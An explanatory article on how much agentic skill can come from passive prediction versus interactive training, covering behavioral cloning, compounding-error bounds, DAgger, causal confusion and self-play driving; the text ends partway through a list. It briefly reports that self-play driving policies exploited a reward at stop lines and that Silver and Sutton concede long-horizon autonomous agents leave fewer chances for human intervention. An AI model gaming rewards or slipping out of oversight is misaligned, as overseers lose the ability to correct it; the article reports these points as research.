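# How much practical agentic skill can come from passive prediction alone

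## Learning by watching and learning by doing

A machine-learning system can learn a skill through passive prediction or interactive training. In passive prediction, a model is trained to predict recorded data, such as text, video or a log of someone driving, and has no influence on what data it receives. In interactive training, the model acts in an environment and learns from the results. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually go through a very long phase of predicting the next word of existing text, then a separate phase of reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earned a reward. So when such a model books a flight or repairs a program, it isn't obvious which phase gave it the skill. How much practical skill can come from prediction alone is an open question. It matters for AI safety because proposals such as Scientist AI rely on a system that predicts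 and does not act.

Suppose an engineer puts two models in control of a bicycle. The first was trained on every cycling manual and every race ever filmed, while the second learned only by riding and falling off several thousand times. The first model has learned many useful facts, including that a rider who wants to turn left first nudges the handlebars to the right. But film doesn't record how hard the rider's hands press on the bars. Professional racers also rarely wobble like beginners, so the films include almost no examples of what the model will face in its first three seconds of riding. The second model can stay upright but has learned nothing about traffic lights. How far would the first model get, and how many falls would it need before it could ride as well as the second?

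How much people can learn by observation alone seems to depend on the skill. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) divides the evidence from child development into learning by observation and learning by action. Between six and twelve months, infants learn by listening to tell apart the sounds of their native language better, and they get worse at telling apart foreign ones. Children learn to walk through action. They roll, crawl, stand and take a few unsteady steps before developing a mature gait, rather than starting by imitating how adults move.

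### The terms

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what an agent has observed to its next action. For the bicycle, the policy takes a camera image and a lean angle and returns a turn of the handlebars.

Behavioral cloning trains a policy to predict the action a demonstrator took in each recorded situation. For example, an engineer might fit sensors to an expert's bicycle, record ten hours of riding, and adjust the network until it gives a high probability to whatever the expert did at each moment. Training maximises the sum of log π(aₜ | oₜ) over the recording, which has no term for whether the bicycle stays upright. Here π is the policy, oₜ is what the rider could observe at time t, and aₜ is what the rider did.

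Reinforcement learning does mention it. Someone chooses a reward r, say one point for every second without a fall, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the state of the world and γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. Online reinforcement learning maximises this total by acting in the environment and learning from the new data. In the bicycle example, the learner rides, falls, adjusts and rides again. Offline reinforcement learning tries to maximise the same total using only a fixed log of actions and rewards. From a log of good and bad riders, it can learn to prefer what the good ones did and to combine the best parts of different rides, but it cannot test a manoeuvre that nobody in the log tried.

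A world model predicts what the agent will observe next, often given an action. For instance, it might predict what the camera will show half a second after a hard left turn. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* describes the standard form as a state-transition model, which computes the next state from the current state and an action. If the predictions are good enough, a policy can practise inside the world model instead of on real equipment. One run of a policy, real or simulated, is called a rollout.

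An inverse dynamics model infers which action someone took from the recording before and after it. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, which describes a system trained on screen recordings, gives an example: if a "K" appears on the screen, someone probably pressed the K key. The technique matters because most video, like the race footage, contains demonstrations but no explicit action labels, a problem *VideoAgentTrek* describes for raw videos.

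Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy encounters when it acts. A cloned rider that leans a little too far is in a situation its expert almost never faced, so its next action is likely to be even worse, and in driving such copying errors can grow quickly. More data only partly solves this because, as Dupoux and colleagues point out, real life always contains new, rare cases and keeps changing after the training data ends.

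### Degrees of passivity

Many training methods fall between watching and doing. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, asked whether an agent that had only read about past experiments could go on to perform new ones. Their agents were trained purely by behavioral cloning, which is entirely passive, but they could intervene on their surroundings at test time, and the positive result depends on that freedom. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), the agent proposes its own actions and learns from the states that follow. Its actions influence its data, so the training is not passive prediction, but the agent receives no reward to indicate whether it did well.

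Since "trained on data" can cover all of this, the label by itself says little. Six questions about a training run pin down how passive it was:

- Who produced the recorded behaviour? In the first experiment of Lampinen and colleagues the demonstrator was an optimal program that explored every variable and then picked the best action. That is a far better teacher than the internet, where skilled and unskilled behaviour sit side by side.
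- Who supplied the action labels? Standard Intelligence paid contractors to label 40,000 hours of screen recordings, trained an inverse dynamics model on those, and let that model label a corpus of 11 million hours. Nearly all the labels are therefore a machine's inferences, resting on a small base of human work.
- Who supplied the rewards, if anyone did? Behavioral cloning needs none. A scored log is a richer thing than a plain recording, because the scores carry information about which actions turned out well.
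- Did the model practise inside a learned simulator? A policy that improves through rollouts in a world model is doing trial and error, even if it never touches the real environment and the world model came entirely from recordings.
- Can the model act at test time? A network with frozen weights may still try something, read the result and try something else.
- Did the data come from another system's trial and error? Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, is the obvious case. The learner only predicts records, but its teacher may have spent months failing and improving.

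The last of these is easy to miss in language models. A base model has been through pretraining only, but its pretraining data can include more than human text. The pretraining data of *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) include action sequences that the developers' own models generated during reinforcement learning. The model studied in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) went through five stages of pretraining, and records resembling agents' task runs were introduced in the third. Both models learned passively, but at least some of the skill in AliceAI's data did not originate that way.

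### What counts as practical skill

Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, a survey of AI agents, name planning, tool use and memory as the core capabilities of an agent. Those are parts of the machinery. To compare a car with a chess program or a robot arm, it is more useful to ask what the system can get done, and five competences cover most of the ground:

- Operating the controls: hitting the right key, turning the wheel by the right amount. Records ought to be strong here, provided that they include the actions.
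- Completing long chains of tasks. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time and a chain of 500 less than 1%. A policy can look excellent step by step and still finish almost nothing.
- Recovering from its own mistakes. Good demonstrators make few mistakes, and their mistakes differ from the learner's. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) compared 100 runs of a language-model agent trained by imitation with 100 runs after further reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning improved recovery after a failed command, and it also made the agent more likely to read back its own work. Recovery was still the weakest of the capabilities measured.
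- Experimenting: acting in order to find something out. Purely observational learners struggle to tell correlation from causation, as Dupoux and colleagues note, and an experiment is the usual remedy.
- Surpassing the demonstrators. This is where a copy looks most obviously stuck, and it is the competence that the main advocates of learning by doing care about most.

### Two positions

David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from their own experience. Silver is known for the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, shared the 2024 Turing Award. They grant that imitation can reproduce many human capabilities to a competent level, but argue that it goes no further. New theorems and technologies are by definition absent from the human record, and the human data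 good enough to improve a strong agent is running out. The data an agent generates for itself, however, gets better as the agent improves.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a system that writes formal mathematical proofs. It started from around a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system that checks each step. A system can thus gain far more experience than the human record it starts from. But the example is slightly awkward for anyone who wants to do without that record, since AlphaProof began with it, and a proof checker is about as clean a source of reward as exists.

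Silver and Sutton also object to the way people usually reward language models. A human expert judges an answer before anyone has tried it, so the model cannot discover a strategy that the expert underrates. They want "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment, such as exam results instead of a teacher's opinion of the lesson, or a report on how the cake tasted instead of a judgement on the recipe. They argue that an agent trained on the human thought of a thousand years ago would have reasoned about physics in theistic terms, and that only contact with the world could have moved it beyond them.

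A more practical argument leads to the same conclusion. Sang and colleagues observe that people can label a photograph cheaply, but a complete record of how someone researched and wrote a report, including every search and abandoned draft, is prohibitively expensive and often infeasible to produce. The web is full of finished reports but has very few records of the work behind them. Reinforcement learning doesn't need those records, because it only requires a way to score the result.

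Sutton goes further on his own than in the joint essay. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put to him the common view that imitation gives a model a good prior, meaning a sensible starting point that experience can then improve. Sutton rejected this. He said language models can predict what a person would say but "don't have the ability to predict what will happen". He counts prediction among the basic processes of animal learning, but he objects to learning from examples of what someone else did. He and Khurram Javed started a company in July 2026 to pursue the alternative, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*.

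Sutton's distinction works better for some records than for others. A transcript of a conversation mostly contains what people said, but a terminal log also contains what the computer did in response to each command. A model that predicts those responses is predicting consequences, as is a model that predicts the next frame of a video. Sutton also told Patel that language models do not change when something unexpected happens, which is true of their weights during ordinary use. But the definition of a reinforcement learning algorithm in his essay with Silver explicitly includes a system that adapts "in-context", by reading feedback without changing its weights. By that standard, a frozen predictor that can act at test time may already be learning by trial and error.

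Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, takes the opposite position in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, saying that the methods of modern AI are "mostly *harnessing*" intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a predictor on a very large corpus. This claim is about intelligence in general. Applied to agents, it would mean that prediction at scale supplies most of the skill and interaction refines it. Standard Intelligence is making the same bet with video. Its *A Brief Fundraising Update* describes a path to scaling agentic capabilities "through video pretraining", although it adds that transformative models will also have to explore actively and build skills in new environments.

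One reason to take this side is that reinforcement learning works by strengthening attempts that earn reward. A model can learn from one success in a thousand tries, but if it never succeeds, every attempt looks equally bad and there is nothing to strengthen. *ERA* (2025), a project that turns vision-language models into embodied agents, ran into this problem. A 3-billion-parameter model trained directly with reinforcement learning scored 0 on all tasks, but the same approach worked after prior training on prepared data. Data built from task trajectories helped most, while general knowledge from outside the environment gave smaller overall gains. These results support the need for records of some kind more than the idea that any sufficiently large body of text will do.

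Progress in prediction does not appear to be slowing, although Silver and Sutton (2025) described progress from supervised learning on human data as "demonstrably slowing". *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The figures measure log-perplexity, roughly how poorly a model predicts each next piece of text on average, on code that OpenAI had kept out of training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, some seven times faster. However, better prediction of code is not the same as better agency, and a falling loss does not by itself show how much of the training data came from people and how much from other models' trial and error.

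"Refines" may also be too weak a word for what interaction does. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) discusses an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who first trained models on individual functions, f and g, and withheld the combination f(g(x)). Later reinforcement learning could teach the models to combine them, and the ability carried over to new settings. The same paper discusses contrasting work by Qin and colleagues on mathematics, where reinforcement learning mostly made models more reliable on problems they could already solve, and weak planning blocked them on less familiar ones. Both results are compatible with the view that models learn component skills from records and learn to combine them through practice. They leave open how many of those skills a model can learn from prediction alone, and whether some can be learned only by acting.

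Silver and Sutton accept that their approach has drawbacks. An agent that acts on its own for long periods, towards long-term goals, gives people fewer chances to intervene, and one that has moved away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. But they argue that such an agent could notice when it is causing concern and change its behaviour, and that the time needed for real-world experiments might slow any runaway improvement. If Pachocki is closer to the truth, developers could have much of the competence before they train anything to pursue a reward.

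## Driving by imitation, and how copying errors grow

Driving was among the first skills taught to a neural network by imitation. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small network that used images from a camera and a laser range finder to choose a direction of travel for a modified Chevy van. The first version, described in *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988), was trained on simulated pictures of roads and could follow real roads under certain conditions. Pomerleau later trained the network on a person's driving instead. According to his *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, ALVINN could learn to control the van in under five minutes from a human driver's reactions, on paved and unpaved roads. The human produced both the recording and the steering labels, nobody supplied a reward, and the trained network then steered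 the van itself.

But good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so five minutes of their driving include almost no examples of how to return from the road's edge. The network needs those examples because its own small mistakes will take it there.

### How small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Suppose that a drive lasts T steps and that each step costs between 0 (in lane) and 1 (off the road). A cloned policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert meets. Their bound is

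cost of the clone ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

To derive the bound, let εₛ be the chance that the clone picks the wrong action in the situation the expert meets at step s, so that the average of εₛ over the drive is ε. Until its first mistake, the clone is where the expert would have been and receives the same penalties. After that, it may be in a situation the recording doesn't cover, and in the worst case it receives a penalty of 1 at every remaining step. A first mistake at step s therefore adds at most T − s + 1 to the total penalty, which is never more than T. Multiplying by εₛ and summing over all the steps gives at most T(ε₁ + … + ε_T), which is T × Tε. T appears twice because the clone has T chances to make a mistake and a mistake can affect up to T steps.

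Some tasks are this bad. *Why Continuous Behavioral Cloning Fails Exponentially*, a blog post by douglasswng, gives a three-state example that translates easily into driving. The road starts with a junction. The expert turns correctly and then cruises at no cost, but a wrong turn ends in a ditch, where every step costs 1. A clone that errs only at the junction, with probability Tε, still has an average error of ε, because the junction is one step out of T. But when it does err, it stays in the ditch for T steps.

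With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, which is ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the bound is 10 steps off course. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the chance that the clone is still on course after t steps is 0.999ᵗ. Summing 1 − 0.999ᵗ over the 100 steps gives an average of about 4.9 steps off course. This average assumes the clone never recovers from a mistake. If it recovers from each mistake in five steps, it makes about 0.1 mistakes per drive and spends about 0.5 steps off course.

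| Steps in the drive | Average steps off course, mistakes permanent | Average steps off course, five steps to undo | Bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 1.0 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 5.0 | 1,000 |

So a policy that is right 99.9% of the time could spend over a third of a 100-second drive in the ditch, or half a second slightly out of lane, with the same score on the recorded data in both cases.

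### Asking the expert again

To get from the permanent column to the five-step column, the road has to allow a recovery and the policy has to know how to make one. Plain cloning does nothing about the policy's half of this. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed an algorithm that does, called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation):

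1. Record the expert and clone the recording.
2. Let the clone drive, and record the situations it gets itself into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations, and add the answers to the data.
4. Retrain on everything collected so far, and repeat.

The extra cost falls to roughly uTε. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards (five, in the example), and ε is now the error in the situations that the learner itself reaches. DAgger can teach a policy to steer back from the verge, but if a mistake can't be undone, such as driving off a cliff, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before.

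Ross and colleagues tested it on a kart-racing game, using a floating track that the kart can fall off at any point. A human expert supplied the steering, and the learner steered from a 25-by-19-pixel version of the screen. With plain cloning, extra laps of human driving made no difference, because the laps were all very similar and none included a recovery. With DAgger, at one lap of training per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. They found the same thing in a Super Mario game, where the demonstrator was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The program always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the cloned Mario often got stuck right up against them.

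In DAgger, the learner's own driving determines which situations go into the data, so it is not passive prediction. It isn't reinforcement learning either, because the learner trains on correct actions supplied by an expert rather than on a reward. DAgger is hard to use in practice because the expert has to say what they would have done in thousands of situations they did not get into, some of which are too dangerous to recreate with a human driver.

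### When the length of the task stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that much of the gap between cloning and learning with an expert on call came from how cloning had been analyzed. The quadratic bound, which had long looked like a strong argument that cloning is fundamentally worse, starts from a given error per step. They instead asked how many recorded runs a learner needs, and looked at each run as a whole.

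For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the idea goes like this. Imagine a finite list of candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. Suppose a wrong candidate would part ways with the expert at some point in a fraction p of runs. The chance that n recorded runs all fail to expose it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the data will almost certainly rule out any candidate whose p is much larger than log(number of candidates)/n. Whichever one survives leaves the expert's path in at most about that fraction of runs. With a million candidates and 10,000 recorded runs, it is about 0.14%. Even if leaving the path forfeits everything, the expected loss is about

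R × log(number of candidates) / n

where R is the most reward that a run can earn. T has disappeared. If every step can earn up to 1, then R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to the length of the drive, which is what people previously thought only methods like DAgger could achieve.

The conditions matter here:

- Training uses the logarithmic loss, which is the sum of log-probabilities from the introduction.
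- The expert's policy is among those the learner can represent.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step, so each step of a recording is evidence about all the others. If every step has its own separate rule, the factor of T comes back.
- The total reward stays within a fixed range when the task gets longer.

For experts who act partly at random, quadratic growth can return when every step carries reward, unless mistakes are recoverable. But where the conditions hold, Foster and colleagues also proved that an expert on call gives no general advantage without further assumptions about the policies. They cloned experts in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, and making the task longer did not make the clones worse. (Reinforcement learning had produced those experts, so the clones were copying skill that came from trial and error.)

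For driving, the doubtful condition is that the policy can represent the expert. A human driver may react to a siren, or to the memory of a child running behind a parked van. If the policy receives only a single camera image, no setting of its weights can reproduce those reactions, and more recordings won't help. Foster and colleagues themselves say that the instability of cloning and the benefits of interaction are probably real in practice, and that existing theory is too coarse to explain them.

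### Why steering is harder to copy than text

A clone that chooses among a few discrete actions can match the expert exactly, but a steering angle is a real number, so some small error always remains. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that this error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, a one-millimetre error that grows by 10% a step reaches nearly 14 metres after 100 steps, whereas a hundred separate one-millimetre errors add up to 10 centimetres.

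Their proof sets up two systems that look identical in the recordings. An analogy is an expert driving two cars perfectly down the centre line, one of which has its steering reversed. Neither car ever drifts, so the recordings don't show which way to turn the wheel to correct a drift. A smooth policy has to extrapolate from the centre line, and whatever it does will be wrong for one of the cars. In that car, each correction makes the drift worse, which leads to a larger wrong correction.

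The result is surprising because it holds even in systems that settle down when left alone. In one simulation, random commands or no commands did worse than the learned policies at first but better later, because their errors did not accumulate. The theorem covers every method that learns only from the expert's recordings, including offline reinforcement learning, as long as the resulting policy is "simple". A simple policy is smooth and depends only on the current state, and any randomness in its actions has the same shape in every state. In unstable systems, no method that learns only from the recordings avoids the problem, even if its policy is not simple.

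In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analysed two common robotics techniques that get around this problem. In action chunking, the policy looks once, predicts a whole sequence of actions and carries it out without looking again. Because it isn't looking, it cannot react wrongly to its own drift, and if the system is stable, the drift dies away in the meantime. Many robot arms are stable in this sense because a fast low-level controller keeps pulling the arm towards the position set by the policy. A car does not drift back to the middle of its lane when nobody steers, so chunking is less useful for driving.

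The other trick is to add random noise to the expert's actions during the demonstration, so the recording includes small departures and the expert's responses to them. Zhang and colleagues proved that this prevents errors from growing exponentially, even when the system is unstable without feedback, provided that the expert can recover from small disturbances. In a simulated humanoid task, adding noise was more reliable than DAgger, whose early policies performed so badly that the situations they collected were of little use.

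Training on these noisy demonstrations is still passive prediction, because engineers collect them before the learner exists. Cloning in this setting needed recordings of recovery, but the learner did not have to make the mistakes itself. Simchowitz and colleagues similarly showed that ordinary cloning works when the expert's own runs are spread out widely enough. But somebody has to know which departures to record. Adding noise to the steering provides examples of correcting a car that is half a metre out of position, but not of responding to a lorry that sheds its load.

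Text avoids most of these difficulties. A language model picks from a finite list of tokens (words or pieces of words), so it can match the recorded choice exactly. Developers already train it with the logarithmic loss, and it uses the same weights at every position. When a model is only writing, each chosen token joins the text and nothing else happens. The negative result from Simchowitz and colleagues depends on the system's response to actions being unknown to the learner, whereas in writing that response is fully known. Ross and colleagues found little left to fix in an older experiment that read handwritten words letter by letter, using each predicted letter to help with the next. DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%, a small gain compared with stopping a kart from falling off the track. Foster and colleagues found that length made little difference to cloned text generators either,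 though they describe those results as more nuanced. When the text is a command to a computer, however, the computer's response matters too, and recovering from errors becomes a problem again.

### Braking because the brake light is on

Cloning can also fail because the policy relies on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two cloned driving policies. The first gets camera images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second gets the same images with the dashboard covered. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well and is a simpler cue than pedestrians, so the first policy learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the policy has braked, so the policy never starts braking. The second policy drives better, despite having less information,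 because it can't rely on the light.

What the learner needs to know is what the expert would do if someone switched the light on or off by hand, which statisticians write as p(action | do(light)). The recordings give only p(action | light). The two can be completely different, and testing on more recordings from the same expert will not reveal it. De Haan and colleagues point to an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained two driving policies in the video game GTA V, one with the car's recent path as an extra input:

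| Input | Prediction error on recorded driving (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.83 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without it | 0.99 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The policy that predicted the human better covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. This is evidence against using prediction scores to measure practical skill.

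Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found what they call the inertia problem in driving policies trained by imitation. While a car waits at a red light, nearly every frame shows it stationary and the driver not accelerating. A policy that knows its own speed learns that stopped cars stay stopped, and has trouble moving off. The demonstrator was a program with privileged information about the simulated town, so poor demonstrations were not the cause. More demonstrations brought diminishing returns and sometimes made driving in unfamiliar conditions worse, since most of the extra data showed the same few ordinary behaviours. None of the methods they tested could reliably handle dense traffic.

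Some of the fixes use only passive prediction. Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which pushed it to use visual cues. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses policies that repeat their previous action, using a method that requires no interaction with the environment during training. This method works because the designers already know which cue is misleading.

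De Haan and colleagues developed a method for cases where nobody knows which cues the expert's actions depend on. They trained one network on recordings alone to represent a policy for every possible subset of cues, then used a limited amount of interaction to choose among those policies. They either asked the expert about situations where the policies disagreed, which took far fewer questions than DAgger, or ran the policies and compared their total rewards.

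Seven years later, nobody has found a general solution. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent cases in robotics, including policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. It notes that each case has so far needed its own fix or an expert on call, which is expensive. Researchers still disagree about whether the problem is causal confusion or ordinary distribution shift caused by feedback.

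### Adding a reward to recorded driving

By 2022 Waymo, the robotaxi company, had enough recordings to test whether quantity solves the problem. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving by a fleet in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. The logs recorded where each car went but not the controls, so an inverse dynamics model supplied the steering and acceleration. They then trained policies in a simulator with a mixed objective:

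expected total reward + λ × log-probability of the recorded actions

The reward penalised only coming within about a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge, so the policy had to learn everything else about driving well from the recordings. Where data are plentiful, both imitation and the reward guide the policy, and in unfamiliar situations the reward takes over.

They compared this with cloning alone, with reinforcement learning alone, and with a form of imitation that practises in the simulator but has no reward for safety, only for resembling the human drivers. A failure is any segment with a collision or a departure from the road. These are the results for policies trained on the most difficult tenth of the segments:

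| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Route covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with simulated practice | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward combined | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes the combination cut failures by 38% compared with the better imitation method and by 55% compared with cloning. Across all scenes, however, imitation with practice had slightly fewer failures and covered more of the route. Reinforcement learning alone produced a car that swerved, braked abruptly and made poor progress. So the reward paid off mainly where human examples were scarce, and part of the price was a more hesitant car. (Lu and colleagues found that a small bonus for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a major loss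 of safety.)

The other vehicles in this simulator also repeat their recorded paths whatever the policy does, so the simulator can't fairly test a policy that departs from the recording. If the policy slows down where the human didn't, the car behind may drive into it. Collisions of this type made up 15 of the 40 failures examined by hand for the combined method, and 6 of 40 for imitation with practice.

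### Driving learned without recordings

One way to get traffic that reacts is to have the policy drive all the cars. In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) did this at Apple with a simulator called Gigaflow, without using any human driving data.

Up to 150 agents share each simulated world, and a single network of six million parameters controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. Each agent has to reach a series of goals on one of eight maps, which the simulator stretches, flips and distorts. Agents earn reward for reaching goals, avoiding collisions and keeping to the lane, and lose it for running red lights, ignoring stop signs and driving jerkily. The weights on these vary at random from agent to agent, so some drive cautiously, others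 run red lights, and a few go against the traffic. An agent can't tell which type it is facing and has to cope with all of them.

A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one eight-GPU machine. That much practice seems to have been necessary. In a test where an accident forces several lanes to merge into one, agents trained for 100 million steps (one step is one agent's move) crashed. After a billion steps they avoided collisions, but only those in the lane nearest the gap got through. Agents in every lane merged reliably only after 100 billion steps.

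The finished policy beat the best specialised systems on three outside benchmarks without training on any of them. Two of the benchmarks use recorded real traffic. On one of those, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the rest happened because simulated cars swerved into it or because the scene began with a collision already under way.

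The most quoted figure is an average of 17.5 years, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents in Gigaflow's own simulator, with noise turned down and every agent set to drive safely. American drivers, on real roads, average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues state that all their work is in simulation and that it largely leaves out perception, since the policy receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly instead of having to recognise the vehicles itself.

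Even so, this is strong evidence that recovering from mistakes and negotiating with other drivers do not require human examples. People did build some knowledge into the maps and the reward, including that red lights matter and that cars belong in lanes.

### A pinch of human data

A chess program that beats all its copies in self-play will probably beat people too. Self-play is weaker for driving because drivers have to cooperate and many of their rules are arbitrary, so a population of copies can settle on any convention that works among themselves. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Gigaflow prevented this with its reward terms. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward minimalistic, while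 Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms and call that approach brittle and labour-intensive. Eugene Vinitsky co-wrote both papers.

Their alternative is to learn the conventions from recordings. They first clone a small sample of human driving and freeze the resulting policy, which they call the anchor. Then they train a new policy from scratch by self-play, with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, plus a penalty for choosing actions to which the anchor assigns low probability. The penalty applies in the situations the new policy reaches, so the anchor is a little like DAgger's expert, but easier to produce and a rather poor driver. Training takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card and covers about 63 years of simulated driving.

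To test the policies, the researchers put them among replayed human drivers in 10,000 scenes that they had kept out of training. SMART is a leading imitation method, here with some extra practice in simulation:

| Method | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Scenes finished cleanly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% | 38% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65% |
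| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Anchoring self-play to half an hour of human driving cut at-fault collisions to a third of the figure for pure self-play, but it more than doubled the rate of leaving the road, so the share of clean finishes hardly changed. The specific benefit is that the anchored policy waits for others where pure self-play drives through narrow gaps. The 30 minutes are not the only human input, because the road layouts, starting positions and goals for self-play all come from Waymo's recordings. Replayed drivers also can't show how real people would respond to the policy.

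Other groups favour using more human data than this, or none. *SPACeR* (2025) takes its human-like signal from a large imitation model, which Cornelisse and colleagues say was trained on the full Waymo dataset and needs a lot of compute to run. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that imitation penalties stop self-play from exploring beyond the recorded behaviour. *SHRED* (2026) uses no recordings, even for the starting positions, and gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians separate rewards and physics.

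*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) shows what can go wrong without human data. The researchers trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to put one on the road. In the test scenarios, the policies nearly always turned from the correct lane and got through intersections without collisions. But they ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. One would expect this over-reliance from policies that have only driven among copies of themselves. The policies also fell short of Gigaflow's results, so some of these faults may come from smaller scale or a weaker reward rather than from self-play.

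Much of the other work in 2026 has focused on perception, which Gigaflow left out. Rendering realistic camera images for every agent would slow self-play enormously. *Pictura* (Yin et al., 2026) avoids this by drawing each scene as simple boxes and lines from the driver's point of view, on the same processor that trains the policy. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses a version of DAgger inside self-play, which needs far less experience than reinforcement learning directly from pixels. A light adaptation step then transfers the policy to real-world images, and the paper presents the method as a replacement for cloning recorded drives.

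Companies are also combining the two sources. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, says its SuperDrive system uses self-play to rehearse difficult encounters millions of times, "anchored in real miles". The learned planner proposes several trajectories, and a separate safety layer checks them for collisions and violations of other basic constraints before the truck follows one.

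## Learning to experiment from records of experiments

The driving policy that braked only when its brake light was on treated an effect of braking as its cause. A standard objection to passive prediction, which generalises from cases like this, is that observation alone usually cannot separate cause from correlation, so a system that only predicts records should never learn what its own actions will do. Lampinen and colleagues quote the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who argued that machine-learning systems based on statistics "are prevented from reasoning about actions, experiments and explanations".

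*Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents* (Lansdell, 2020) gives an example that can be pictured with three lamps. In one wiring, lamp 1 turns on lamp 2 a second later, and lamp 2 turns on lamp 3 a second after that. In the other, lamp 1 turns on both, lamp 2 after one second and lamp 3 after two. If lamp 2 never comes on without lamp 1, the two wirings produce the same flashes, and nobody could tell them apart by watching. Turning on lamp 2 by hand would reveal which wiring it is, because lamp 3 follows only in the first.

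It doesn't matter whose hand it is, though. Lansdell trained small networks to name the correct wiring after ten time steps. A network that saw only undisturbed flashing had no way to do this. A network that watched random disturbances from outside, with a signal marking which lamp they hit, solved the task after a few thousand trials, and so did a network that controlled the disturbances itself. (Reinforcement learning taught these networks to read the evidence, so their training was interactive even where the evidence was second-hand.)

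A passive learner's data can therefore include interventions that somebody else made. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the experimental results in a scientific paper are still interventional data for someone who only reads the paper. The web holds many such records, from journal articles to accounts of debugging.

### Explore, then exploit

Records of old experiments still contain no information about a system that nobody has experimented on. Lampinen and colleagues reply that a model can learn from them how to experiment, and then run its own experiments when it meets something new. Their argument divides the demonstrator's behaviour into two stages:

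1. Explore. The demonstrator sets each variable in turn and watches what happens to the others. This routine is the same whatever the causal structure is, so a model that has learned it from the records can repeat it on an unfamiliar system.
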